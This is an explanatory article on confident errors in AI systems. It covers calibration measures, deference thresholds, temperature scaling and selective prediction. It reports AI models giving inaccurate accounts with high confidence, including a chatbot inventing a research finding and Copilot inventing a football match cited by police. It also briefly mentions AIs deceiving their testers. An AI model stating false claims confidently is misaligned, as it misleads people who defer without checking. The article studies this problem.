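# Confident errors: measuring and finding the mistakes people are least likely to check

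## What a confident error is and why it matters when people defer

A confident error is a wrong output that a system delivers with high confidence. Machine-learning researchers separate such errors from ordinary mistakes because people are more likely to act on an answer without checking it when it looks certain. A system with a high average score can therefore still do harm through the few mistakes that nobody checks.

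One such mistake helped to keep supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv out of a match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham, in November 2025. West Midlands Police had told the city's Safety Advisory Group about an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, according to The Independent's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (2026). No such match took place, as a fixture list would have shown in a minute. The chief constable first blamed a Google search, as Steerpike recounted in the *Spectator*, then admitted to MPs that the match came from Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* called it a "hallucination", the usual word for a fluent but false output. An official inspector later found the force's validation of intelligence a cause for "significant concern", according to the Commons debate on Westminster Brief.

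### Four signals of confidence

Confidence is how sure a system is, or appears, that an output is right. It can show in an internal probability, a stated number, the wording of an answer, or the choice to answer at all.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its internal probabilities are the ones it computes for every candidate token before picking one. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can take the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to one, and use the largest as the confidence. Free text is harder because the evaluator has to combine the probabilities of many tokens. *I-CALM* (2026) points out that the result depends on the combining rule and on the length and phrasing of the answer. The same claim can therefore get different scores when it is worded differently. Where a company keeps these probabilities private,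 researchers often ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence.

A stated number is what the model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is. Wording includes hedges such as "probably", and their absence. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking the chatbot Claude to summarise a study he had co-written. Claude wrote that the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study was qualitative and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his own. He writes that a figure like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked". Answering when the system could have declined to answer (abstention) is also a signal, even if the answer contains no number or hedge.

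These signals often disagree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared them across 23 fairly small open models and seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched actual accuracy best, and the confidence numbers the models stated matched it worst. Without answer options, hedging words did slightly better than token probabilities, which in free text measure fluency more than truth. Part of the disagreement comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It brought the verbal signals closer to actual accuracy and pushed the internal ones further from it. Readers also disagree about how sure an answer sounds. Native speakers asked to judge this gave ranges that averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, and Japanese readers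 took high-certainty phrases to express less certainty than readers of the other six languages did.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that models' confidence ratings predicted whether they would stand by an answer considerably better than whether the answer was right. In the experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. It was later asked to either commit to the answer or replace it with "I don't know", a choice the first prompt had not mentioned. The model might simply have withdrawn the answers it had rated low, so Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted withdrawal (a median of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but had no consistent relation to correctness (0.49). In the most extreme case, one model stated a confidence of 100 more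 than 98% of the time on a test where the four models compared got between 29% and 49% of answers right.

Those results come from models without step-by-step reasoning. The main finding held for reasoning models, but token probabilities lost their advantage, and the stated rating predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between stated and probability-based confidence. Because one signal can't substitute for the other, a count of "confident errors" means little unless the evaluator says which signal it uses.

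### Calibration, thresholds and unknown unknowns

A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the outputs it assigns 90% confidence are correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of outputs with similar confidence.

Defining a confident error also requires a confidence threshold, τ. An output counts as confident if its confidence is at or above τ, and a confident error is a confident output that is wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated system can make confident errors. If it gives 10,000 answers at 95% confidence, about 500 will be wrong, and with τ at 0.9 all of those are confident errors. If the system is miscalibrated, the user can't tell from its confidence how many errors to expect.

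Older machine-learning work calls a confident error an unknown unknown, and an error at low confidence a known unknown. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give an example of each. In the example of a known unknown, a model learns a wave-shaped curve from data covering a limited range. Its predictions go wrong beyond that range, but its error band also widens, so anyone looking at the plot can see where to stop relying on it. In the example of an unknown unknown, a model trained to recognise handwritten digits is given pictures of clothing. Every answer it can give is wrong, but its uncertainty is very low for some of the pictures.

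### Deference as a rule

Deference means accepting a system's output without independently checking it. In the simplest model, a person checks whatever falls below a threshold and accepts the rest. Some workflows build in this rule. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025), a filter accepts some of the AI's grades automatically and sends the others to a human grader. Making the filter stricter reduces the risk of accepting a wrong grade but gives the human graders more work.

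Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out where a rational person would put the threshold. Suppose a correct decision earns one point and a mistake costs β points. Doing the task oneself costs a further λ in time and effort, and the person gets it right with probability a. Accepting an output that is right with probability p then earns p − (1 − p)β on average, while doing the task oneself earns a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is the better choice whenever p is at least

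τ = a − λ / (1 + β).

If λ is half a point and β, the penalty for a mistake, is one point, the threshold for a person who never makes mistakes is 0.75. For someone who is right only 80% of the time, it drops to 0.55. If the penalty is five points instead, the threshold for the person who never makes mistakes rises to almost 0.92.

Under this rule, every error above the threshold goes through because nobody checks those cases. Errors below it do the team no additional harm, since the person redoes those cases anyway. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a system is. On one artificial dataset, Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple classifier to maximise the team's payoff. Its accuracy fell by more than 16 percentage points, mostly on cases the person would have redone, but the team's actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The benefit was less dependable on real data.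 For predicting deaths in hospital, the payoff calculated from the model's own probabilities rose, but the payoff the team actually earned fell.

The derivation generously assumes that the person takes the system's confidence as its true chance of being right, and that this trust is warranted. Bansal and colleagues warn that in real settings the policy "can be dangerous", because a model with a good record can still fail in unexpected ways when conditions change.

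### Why the threshold belongs to the user

The threshold τ depends only on the person's skill, the effort of checking and the harm a mistake would do, not on the AI system. So a wrong output with a confidence of 0.7 is a confident error for someone who is right 80% of the time, but someone who never errs would check it and catch the mistake. Researchers often choose a round number instead. *Who Should I Trust* (2023), for example, sorts an AI's recommendations into four groups, one of them "High & Wrong", using a cut-off of 0.7 taken from earlier papers. If the cut-off is below the level at which users stop checking, the count includes mistakes they would have caught, and if it is above that level, the count leaves out mistakes they would accept.

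Real users don't follow the formula neatly. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots. Of these, 39 never verified responses, 14 always did, and the other 947 sometimes did. In the eight interviews before the survey, people described a confidence display as a guide to how much to check. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others read a percentage as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source, and several switched interpretations mid-interview.

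People also may not check an AI's output even when they have the chance. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews with compulsory checkpoints, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without further checking, after a short time with the tool. These were questionnaire answers, and what the participants would leave unchecked in their everyday work might differ.

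The simple rule also fails in some settings. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment on lie detection, people who worked with a low-accuracy model moved further from its verdicts as its confidence rose. In a task like that, there may be no confidence level above which people defer. The threshold therefore needs to be measured, by recording which outputs people look up, correct or pass on unread, and at what confidence. The measurement has to use the confidence signal those people see. Token probabilities may be the best-calibrated signal on a multiple-choice test, but a police officer reading a chatbot's answer responds to its wording.

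### When deferring is rational

Philosophers have long asked whether people should defer at all, usually with human experts in mind. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the question to AI systems that reliably outperform the people who consult them. One position, preemptionism, holds that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. The main argument for it is that if the system has a better track record than the user, mixing in the user's own judgement will on balance lead to more errors.

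Lange rejects this, partly because of how AI systems fail. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate, contradict themselves, or break the standards of their field, and a layperson can sometimes notice. He argues that AI systems lack these "epistemic failure markers", and that their good statistics make users more likely to think them infallible. The psychologist Danny Oppenheimer makes a similar point in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. He says people learn from birth to read cues such as a furrowed brow or a slow answer, and chatbots offer few such cues. In a study he co-wrote, an earlier version of Google's Gemini identified on average fewer than one of 20 sketches in a drawing game, and afterwards estimated its score at 14.4.

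Lange's claim is a little too strong for language models, which do hedge and sometimes decline to answer. But these expressions of uncertainty are a poor guide to when the models are wrong, as Kumaran found for stated confidence.

Lange proposes replacing preemptionism with a view that treats an AI's output as one weighty reason among others. Users should defer by default, but not if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider. He thinks few current systems qualify for even this conditional deference, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. All four conditions are more robust than a rule based on displayed confidence because they draw on information from outside the answer.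 But a user who lacks that information will defer, and users will still accept a confident error inside a proven domain, as they would under the threshold rule.

Deference can extend well beyond accepting single answers. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post from an AI safety research group, uses the word for having AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Deference can also be partial, with AIs trusted on some tasks while humans keep others. The post describes full deference as very risky, but probably the best option left if developers run out of time. Much of this work is open-ended and conceptual, and humans cannot check it effectively, so developers would have to test the systems on tasks they can check and hope that good behaviour carries over to the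 rest. The post sets aside the separate problem of AIs that deliberately deceive their testers.

In the formula from Bansal and colleagues, the threshold can never be higher than a, the person's own chance of getting the task right. If that chance is 30%, a rational person accepts any answer with confidence above 30%, however harmful a mistake would be, and nearly every error goes unchecked.

Views differ on how evaluations should treat confident errors. One view is that well-chosen average scores already account for them. A second is that evaluations should count confident errors separately, a third that they should penalise wrong guesses so that systems abstain more often, and a fourth that they should judge each error by its severity (the harm it does if someone acts on it) and by the evidence behind the output. The choice depends on whether confident errors make people trust a system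 less or more, whether a deliberate search can find them, and whether a sample of practical size can show how often they occur.

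## The case for average scores

Defenders of average scores accept that confident errors do harm. They argue that a well-chosen average over all answers already penalizes these errors, so counting them separately adds no information.

Half of the argument is about calibration. If a system is calibrated, on average at most a fraction 1 − τ of its answers with confidence at or above a threshold τ will be wrong, so its users know in advance the highest error rate to expect among those answers. Someone who has set τ with the formula from Bansal and colleagues has already judged that rate acceptable in exchange for not checking every answer.

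Real systems are rarely calibrated, so the argument also has to address how to score them. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score when a system reports its true probability of being right. Under such a rule, a system that is too confident in its wrong answers scores worse than it would with accurate confidence, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a threshold.

There is also a practical argument for average scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and that most benchmarks already supply both. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score alongside the main score.

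### Four averages

Suppose a system gives N answers. For answer i, let pᵢ be the confidence, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of right answers and ignores confidence altogether:

Accuracy = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sorted answers into bands of equal width, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and weighted it by the band's share of the answers. With n(b) answers in band b:

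ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − average confidence(b)|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The logarithmic score, which machine-learning researchers also call log loss or cross-entropy, takes the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

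Lower is better for all of these except accuracy.

The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper. To see why, suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system gives it confidence p. The expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. The expected logarithmic penalty has slope (p − q) / (p(1 − p)) in p, so it is also lowest at p = q.

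Accuracy isn't proper because, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, a system can score 100% with badly wrong probabilities as long as its top answer is always right. ECE isn't proper either, because a system can bring it close to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues showed this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), using a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty. A method that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, although it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. A method that had access to each question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01. The Brier score did separate the two methods, at 0.25 and 0.17.

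The two proper scores treat a confident error very differently:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 9.21 |

The Brier penalty stops at 1, so a wrong answer at 0.9999 is penalized only a little more than one at 0.9. The logarithmic penalty rises by 2.3 with every extra nine and has no upper limit. That makes it the natural choice for anyone worried about confident errors, but a single wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 makes the whole average infinite. Models do state 100% confidence, and one that Kumaran tested did so almost every time. The evaluator then has to cap the confidence at, say, 0.999, and the cap can affect which system scores better.

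Both scores also average losses over users. Suppose a user with threshold t has a loss of t from accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t from needlessly checking a right one. Accepting is then the better choice exactly when the chance of a right answer is at least t. At confidence p, a wrong answer gives a loss of t to every user whose threshold is at or below p, and a right answer gives a loss of 1 − t to every user whose threshold is above p. Summing these losses over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, then doubling the total, gives the Brier score. The logarithmic score sums the same losses with a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) on each threshold, so a user with a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as a user with a threshold of 0.5.

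This is a serious argument for averages, because any count of confident errors suits only the users who share its threshold. But it also means that each score depends on an assumed mix of users. The Brier score's mix includes few people who rely on a prediction only when it is nearly certain, and those are the people an error at 0.995 confidence misleads.

### Two systems with 500 errors each

A made-up example shows how much the choice of average matters. Systems C and D each give 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. Both have a confidence of 0.995 on 8,000 answers, of which C gets 240 wrong and D gets 40 wrong. On the other 2,000, C has a confidence of 0.77 and gets 260 wrong, while D has a confidence of 0.57 and gets 460 wrong.

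Both systems have an accuracy of 9,500/10,000, or 95%. For the ECE, system C is right 97% of the time in its upper group, a gap of 0.025, and 87% in its lower group, a gap of 0.10. System D is right 99.5% of the time in its upper group, a gap of zero, and 77% in its lower group, a gap of 0.20.

ECE of C = 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04

ECE of D = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04

Systems C and D have the same ECE because ECE ignores the direction of a gap. System C is overconfident in its upper group, where people are least likely to check. System D's only gap is underconfidence in its lower group, which at worst leads to some unnecessary checking.

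For the other two scores, each wrong answer at 0.995 costs 0.995² = 0.990 Brier points or −ln 0.005 = 5.298 logarithmic points. The same calculation for every kind of answer gives these totals:

| Answers | Brier, C | Brier, D | Logarithmic, C | Logarithmic, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, at 0.995 | 237.6 | 39.6 | 1,271.6 | 211.9 |
| Right, at 0.995 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Wrong, lower group | 154.2 | 149.5 | 382.1 | 388.2 |
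| Right, lower group | 92.0 | 284.7 | 454.8 | 865.7 |
| Total divided by 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.151 |

On the Brier score, system C loses 198 more points than system D because of its 200 extra confident errors. D loses 193 more points than C because of its low confidence in right answers, so the two faults nearly cancel. On the logarithmic score, C loses an extra 1,060 points for its confident errors and D loses an extra 411 for its low confidence, so D is clearly ahead.

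People who check only the lower group miss 240 errors with system C and 40 with system D. Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score barely reflect this sixfold difference, but the logarithmic score shows it. The example is therefore evidence against careless averaging, but an evaluator who used the logarithmic score would have chosen the right system. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures ranking, would also have worked. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.67 for C and 0.88 for D.

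Still, a logarithmic score of 0.215 doesn't show where the loss came from. The calibrated system described earlier, with 500 errors among 10,000 answers at 0.95, has a logarithmic score of 0.199, better than C's. Yet someone who accepts every answer above 0.9 would let through all 500 of its errors, compared with 240 of C's. To find this difference, the evaluator has to go back to the rows of the table or report the error rate among answers above a confidence threshold.

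### Temperature scaling

An obvious remedy for overconfidence is to lower the model's confidence. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were much more overconfident than older ones, and their explanation suggests that training on a proper score may not be enough to prevent this. Developers train classifiers to minimise the logarithmic score, which is a proper score. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower that score by raising its confidence on them, and the extra confidence carries over to new examples, where it isn't justified. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the logarithmic score.

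Their remedy, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number. A classifier computes a raw score z for each option and converts the raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a temperature T before the conversion:

probability of option k = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all options j

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence in the top option, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite. The developer fits the temperature on a separate set of labelled examples and then keeps it fixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the procedure doesn't change which option ranks first, so it can't reduce accuracy.

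Temperature scaling often works well. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, tested it on the models' token probabilities. All the general-purpose models were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, and fitting one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But the rates of false alarms and misses did not change, and neither did the order of the items from most to least confident. A moderation team that sent the least confident tenth to a human reviewer would have sent the same items before and after scaling.

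A single temperature rescales every answer's raw scores in the same way. A right answer and a wrong answer with the same raw scores therefore get the same new confidence, whatever the temperature. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) found the same limit in question answering, where a higher temperature lowered confidence in wrong answers, as it should, but also in right ones.

For System C, with "right" and "wrong" as the two options, the temperature that minimises the logarithmic score is about 1.37. It lowers confidence from 0.995 to 0.979 in the upper group and from 0.77 to 0.71 in the lower group. The logarithmic score improves from 0.215 to 0.202, but the ECE stays at 0.04 because the lower group, which was already underconfident, becomes more so. The 240 confident errors still have the same confidence as 7,760 right answers, because rescaling can't split a group. A user who checks answers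 below 0.98 would now check all 8,000, and one who checks answers below 0.95 would still check none of them.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, put this limit in mathematical form. They split the expected squared penalty into three parts:

expected penalty = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

Outcome noise is the uncertainty that remains even when everything about the question and answer is known. Hidden information is the variation in the true chance of being right among answers that share a confidence level. Mapping error is the squared gap between that confidence and the group's accuracy, and it is the only part that rescaling can remove. In their example, a system has a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, 80% are right, and the 20% that are wrong all confuse minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 makes the system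 perfectly calibrated but reduces the penalty only from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all hidden information, because anyone who checked the units could predict each failure. For system C, the mapping error is 0.0025 out of a Brier score of 0.0484, so even perfect recalibration would leave about 95% of the penalty.

A low ECE can also be the wrong thing to aim for. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) applied temperature scaling to models that label the pixels of an image and were already close to calibrated. For one method, the ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043, and which pixels were deferred didn't change.

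To separate confident errors from right answers that look equally sure, a developer needs another signal about each answer, such as a check by another model. Dey and colleagues found that predictors with access to richer signals could improve confidence estimates, but that converting the result back into a rescaled version of the old score could lose the improvement. They also found that a lower average penalty did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to review. This is a problem for the case for averages, which assumes that a better score means fewer harmful mistakes.

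### How well calibrated are current models?

Developers rarely report the figures this view depends on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the GPT-4 report had included some. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who usually have to rely on the confidence a model states when asked.

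ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some of the questions were nearly impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Random guessing among four options, with a stated confidence of 25%, would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score of 0.103.

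The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.04. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so varying confidence improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10, far more than it improved the model's. However, this is one person's result, and the questions were chosen to expose bad calibration.

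Newer models still overstate their confidence on harder work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a small study from the company Toryx, AI agents answered 41 finance and insurance questions three times each from a folder of documents. With irrelevant documents mixed in, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more on 118 of 123 answers, so a user who checked only its less confident answers would have checked five. Its confidence on those 118 averaged 98.4, and 81% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a confidence of 90 or more on 81 answers, with an average of 93.5, and 89% of them were right. The true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller, because Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers over their format.

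In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast for these was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem. The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the eight problems with forecasts between 80% and 89%, the model settled three.

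These failures aren't confident errors in the usual sense. The model made its forecasts before attempting the problems, and most of the failed attempts left a problem open without claiming a solution. Choosing only problems with a forecast of at least 50% also favours those whose chances the model had overestimated. But the experiment shows that confidence can be far too high on average and still be useful for deciding where to look first.

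Outside estimators have not closed the gap. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of attaching a confidence score to the answers of six open reasoning models, using 347,496 recorded solutions. No method achieved both the best ECE (0.148) and the best AUROC (0.672).

Calibration figures also depend heavily on the questions and their format. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, measured the stated confidence of the older model GPT-4o on several sets of factual questions. The model got 90% right with an ECE of 0.07 on TriviaQA, which is fairly easy, and 35% right with an ECE of 0.45 on the much harder SimpleQA. When Chhikara gave it the same SimpleQA questions with four answers to choose from, one of them correct, accuracy rose to 73% and the ECE fell to 0.04. Before using a published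 calibration score to decide what to leave unchecked, a user therefore needs to know that the test questions resembled their own in both difficulty and format.

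## The case for counting confident errors separately

Even the logarithmic score, which ranks system D above system C, doesn't show that C's users will miss six times as many mistakes. Supporters of a separate count want evaluations to report those mistakes directly. *FALCON-Discover* (2026) gives the general reason that a model can look well calibrated overall and still make a small group of highly confident, wrong predictions. Most supporters want the count reported alongside average scores.

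### Four measures

Turning a count of confident errors into a rate requires choosing what to divide by. Suppose a system gives N outputs, of which K are confident, W are wrong and F are both.

F/N is the share of all outputs that are confidently wrong. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) calls it the False Trust rate. F/K is the error rate among confident outputs, and F/W is the share of errors that are confident. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) defines a fourth measure, Confidence on Error, which is the average confidence of all the wrong outputs and requires no threshold.

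With τ at 0.9, systems C and D compare as follows:

| Measure | System C | System D | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Trust rate, F/N | 240/10,000 = 2.4% | 40/10,000 = 0.4% | How often will the system mislead someone who accepts every confident output? |
| Error rate among confident outputs, F/K | 240/8,000 = 3% | 40/8,000 = 0.5% | This output looks confident, so how likely is it to be wrong? |
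| Confident share of errors, F/W | 240/500 = 48% | 40/500 = 8% | How many of the errors will people miss if they check only the other outputs? |
| Confidence on Error | 0.88 | 0.60 | How sure does the system look when it is wrong? |

D does best on all four measures, but the measures can disagree. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports results for six models that attach a probability to the option they choose. On 1,273 questions, Kev 4B made six errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more and JEV 1.13 made 15, so Kev has the lower False Trust rate (0.5% against 1.2%). Kev made few confident errors mainly because it was rarely confident, reaching 0.9 on only 199 answers against JEV's 877. Among these confident answers, Kev's error rate was higher (3.0% against 1.7%). Kev also had the worst Brier score of the six.

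*FirmCORe* (2026), a benchmark about which companies could usefully work together, asked models to label their confidence. Qwen3.6-27B labelled 90% of its Chinese-language predictions "High", and 32% of those were wrong. A label used that often hardly helps anyone decide what to check.

Average confidence doesn't show how often an assistant makes confident errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted the legal cases that each assistant got wrong while rating its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. ChatGPT stated the highest average confidence (9.4) but had the lowest rate of confident errors, at 6.7% of cases, compared with 31.7% for Meta AI.

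The confident share of errors is the easiest of the four to misread. In the test of AI agents by Sánchez, models from six labs stated a confidence of 80 or more on 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72%. Checking only the hesitant answers would therefore have missed most of the errors. But the 72% doesn't measure how common the errors were. If D's developer fixed 400 of its low-confidence errors, the confident share would rise from 8% to 40%, although no user would be worse off.

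### False Trust in generated code

Siddiq and colleagues had three models write Python programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six levels of randomness, for a total of 36,000. They ran every program and counted it as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood a known attack. In a separate request, they asked the model how likely its program was to be secure. They set the confidence threshold τ at 0.8, where they assumed developers would be most likely to stop reviewing, though they did not measure this.

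The False Trust rate was 33.9% for GPT-4o-mini, 17.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 38.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. These rates are high in large part because only 5% to 17% of the programs were secure. About 39% of GPT-4o-mini's failures had a stated confidence of 0.8 or more.

The paper also shows how easily the denominators get mixed up. Its advice to developers is that GPT-4o-mini's outputs above 0.8 are insecure "about 33% of the time", but 33.9% is the share of all outputs that were both insecure and above 0.8. Only about 14% of the programs were secure, so even if the model was confident about all of those, at least 34 in every 48 confident programs, or 71%, were insecure. A later table gives Qwen3-Coder-Next a False Trust rate of 100% on a set in which 5.8% of programs were secure, which is impossible if the denominator is all outputs. Another table puts the three models at 16.9%, 9.6% and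 9.0% on what appear to be the same tasks and the same signal. These discrepancies make the exact rates and the order of the models unreliable, but the results still support the finding that models are often confident in insecure code.

The choice of confidence signal affected the rate even more than the choice of model. Measuring confidence by token probabilities instead of stated confidence raised the rate to about 85% for GPT-4o-mini and 83% for Gemini-2.0-Flash. Measuring it by the share of a task's 20 programs that were found secure lowered the rate to below 1% for all three models. That share comes from the security tests, so a developer could not know it before testing the code.

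Siddiq and colleagues then gave the models 125 real vulnerabilities to fix inside existing software projects, and the False Trust rate was between 70% and 83%. Part of the increase occurred because a fix counted as insecure if the project no longer compiled. Such failures explained 45% to 82% of the accompanying rise in ECE.

### When errors are rare

Average scores are worst at revealing confident errors in very accurate systems. Li and colleagues studied models that read supercomputer logs and classify each stretch as normal or anomalous. Confidence on Error often exceeded 0.9 even where ECE was moderate, and the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. For example, lengthening the stretch from 5 messages to 30 improved Confidence on Error from 0.98 to 0.90 but worsened ECE from 0.13 to 0.17.

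In another experiment, accuracy was above 99.9% and ECE was close to zero at every model size, yet Confidence on Error rose from 0.90 to almost 0.99 as the models grew. This rise could hardly affect ECE, because when fewer than one output in a thousand is wrong, the errors can add at most 0.001 to it.

The rise is weaker evidence than it looks for Li and colleagues' view that larger models become overconfident in their mistakes. Even a perfectly calibrated system that gives every output 0.999 confidence will have that confidence in its errors. High confidence on errors is therefore normal in a system that is nearly always right, and the figure means little without the error rate. High confidence on errors matters more here because the models' confidence was often above 0.9 when they mistook an anomaly for normal activity, and no alarm would have prompted anyone to look. The models were much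 less confident in their false alarms.

Counting errors above several confidence thresholds gives a fuller picture. *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) used 16,363 images to test a plant-health classifier small enough for a phone. The classifier was right 98.46% of the time, with an ECE of 1.58%. Of its 252 errors, 82 had a confidence above 0.95, 18 were above 0.99 and none were above 0.999. A grower who accepted every prediction above 0.95 without checking would miss about a third of the errors. The test images came from the same collections as the training data, and Ahmed and Abbas warn that the results do not describe performance on unfamiliar farms.

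### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, the system applies the threshold rule itself, answering the cases it is confident about and passing the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, K/N, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers, F/K. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. At 80% coverage, risk is 3% for system C and 0.5% for system D, while at full coverage it is 5% for both.

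A curve like this can show where a threshold stops helping. Ahmed and Abbas chose thresholds on one set of images and applied them to another. At about 95% coverage, 99.67% of the accepted answers were right. Cutting coverage to 80% raised that only to 99.68%. The reviewer would see about 2,500 more images, but the accepted errors would fall only from about 51 to 42. The classifier's confidence can't separate the remaining errors from its best answers.

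Researchers often compare systems with a single number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). They rank a system's N answers from most to least confident, work out the error rate among the top k for every k from 1 to N, and average the results. A lower AURC is better. If ties are broken at random, C has an AURC of 0.032 and D has 0.010.

This average gives the most confident errors an enormous weight. An error in position k counts towards the error rate at k and at every later position, so its weight is

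1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. With 10,000 answers, an error ranked first has a weight of 9.8, which is 14 times the weight of an error ranked in the middle (0.7).

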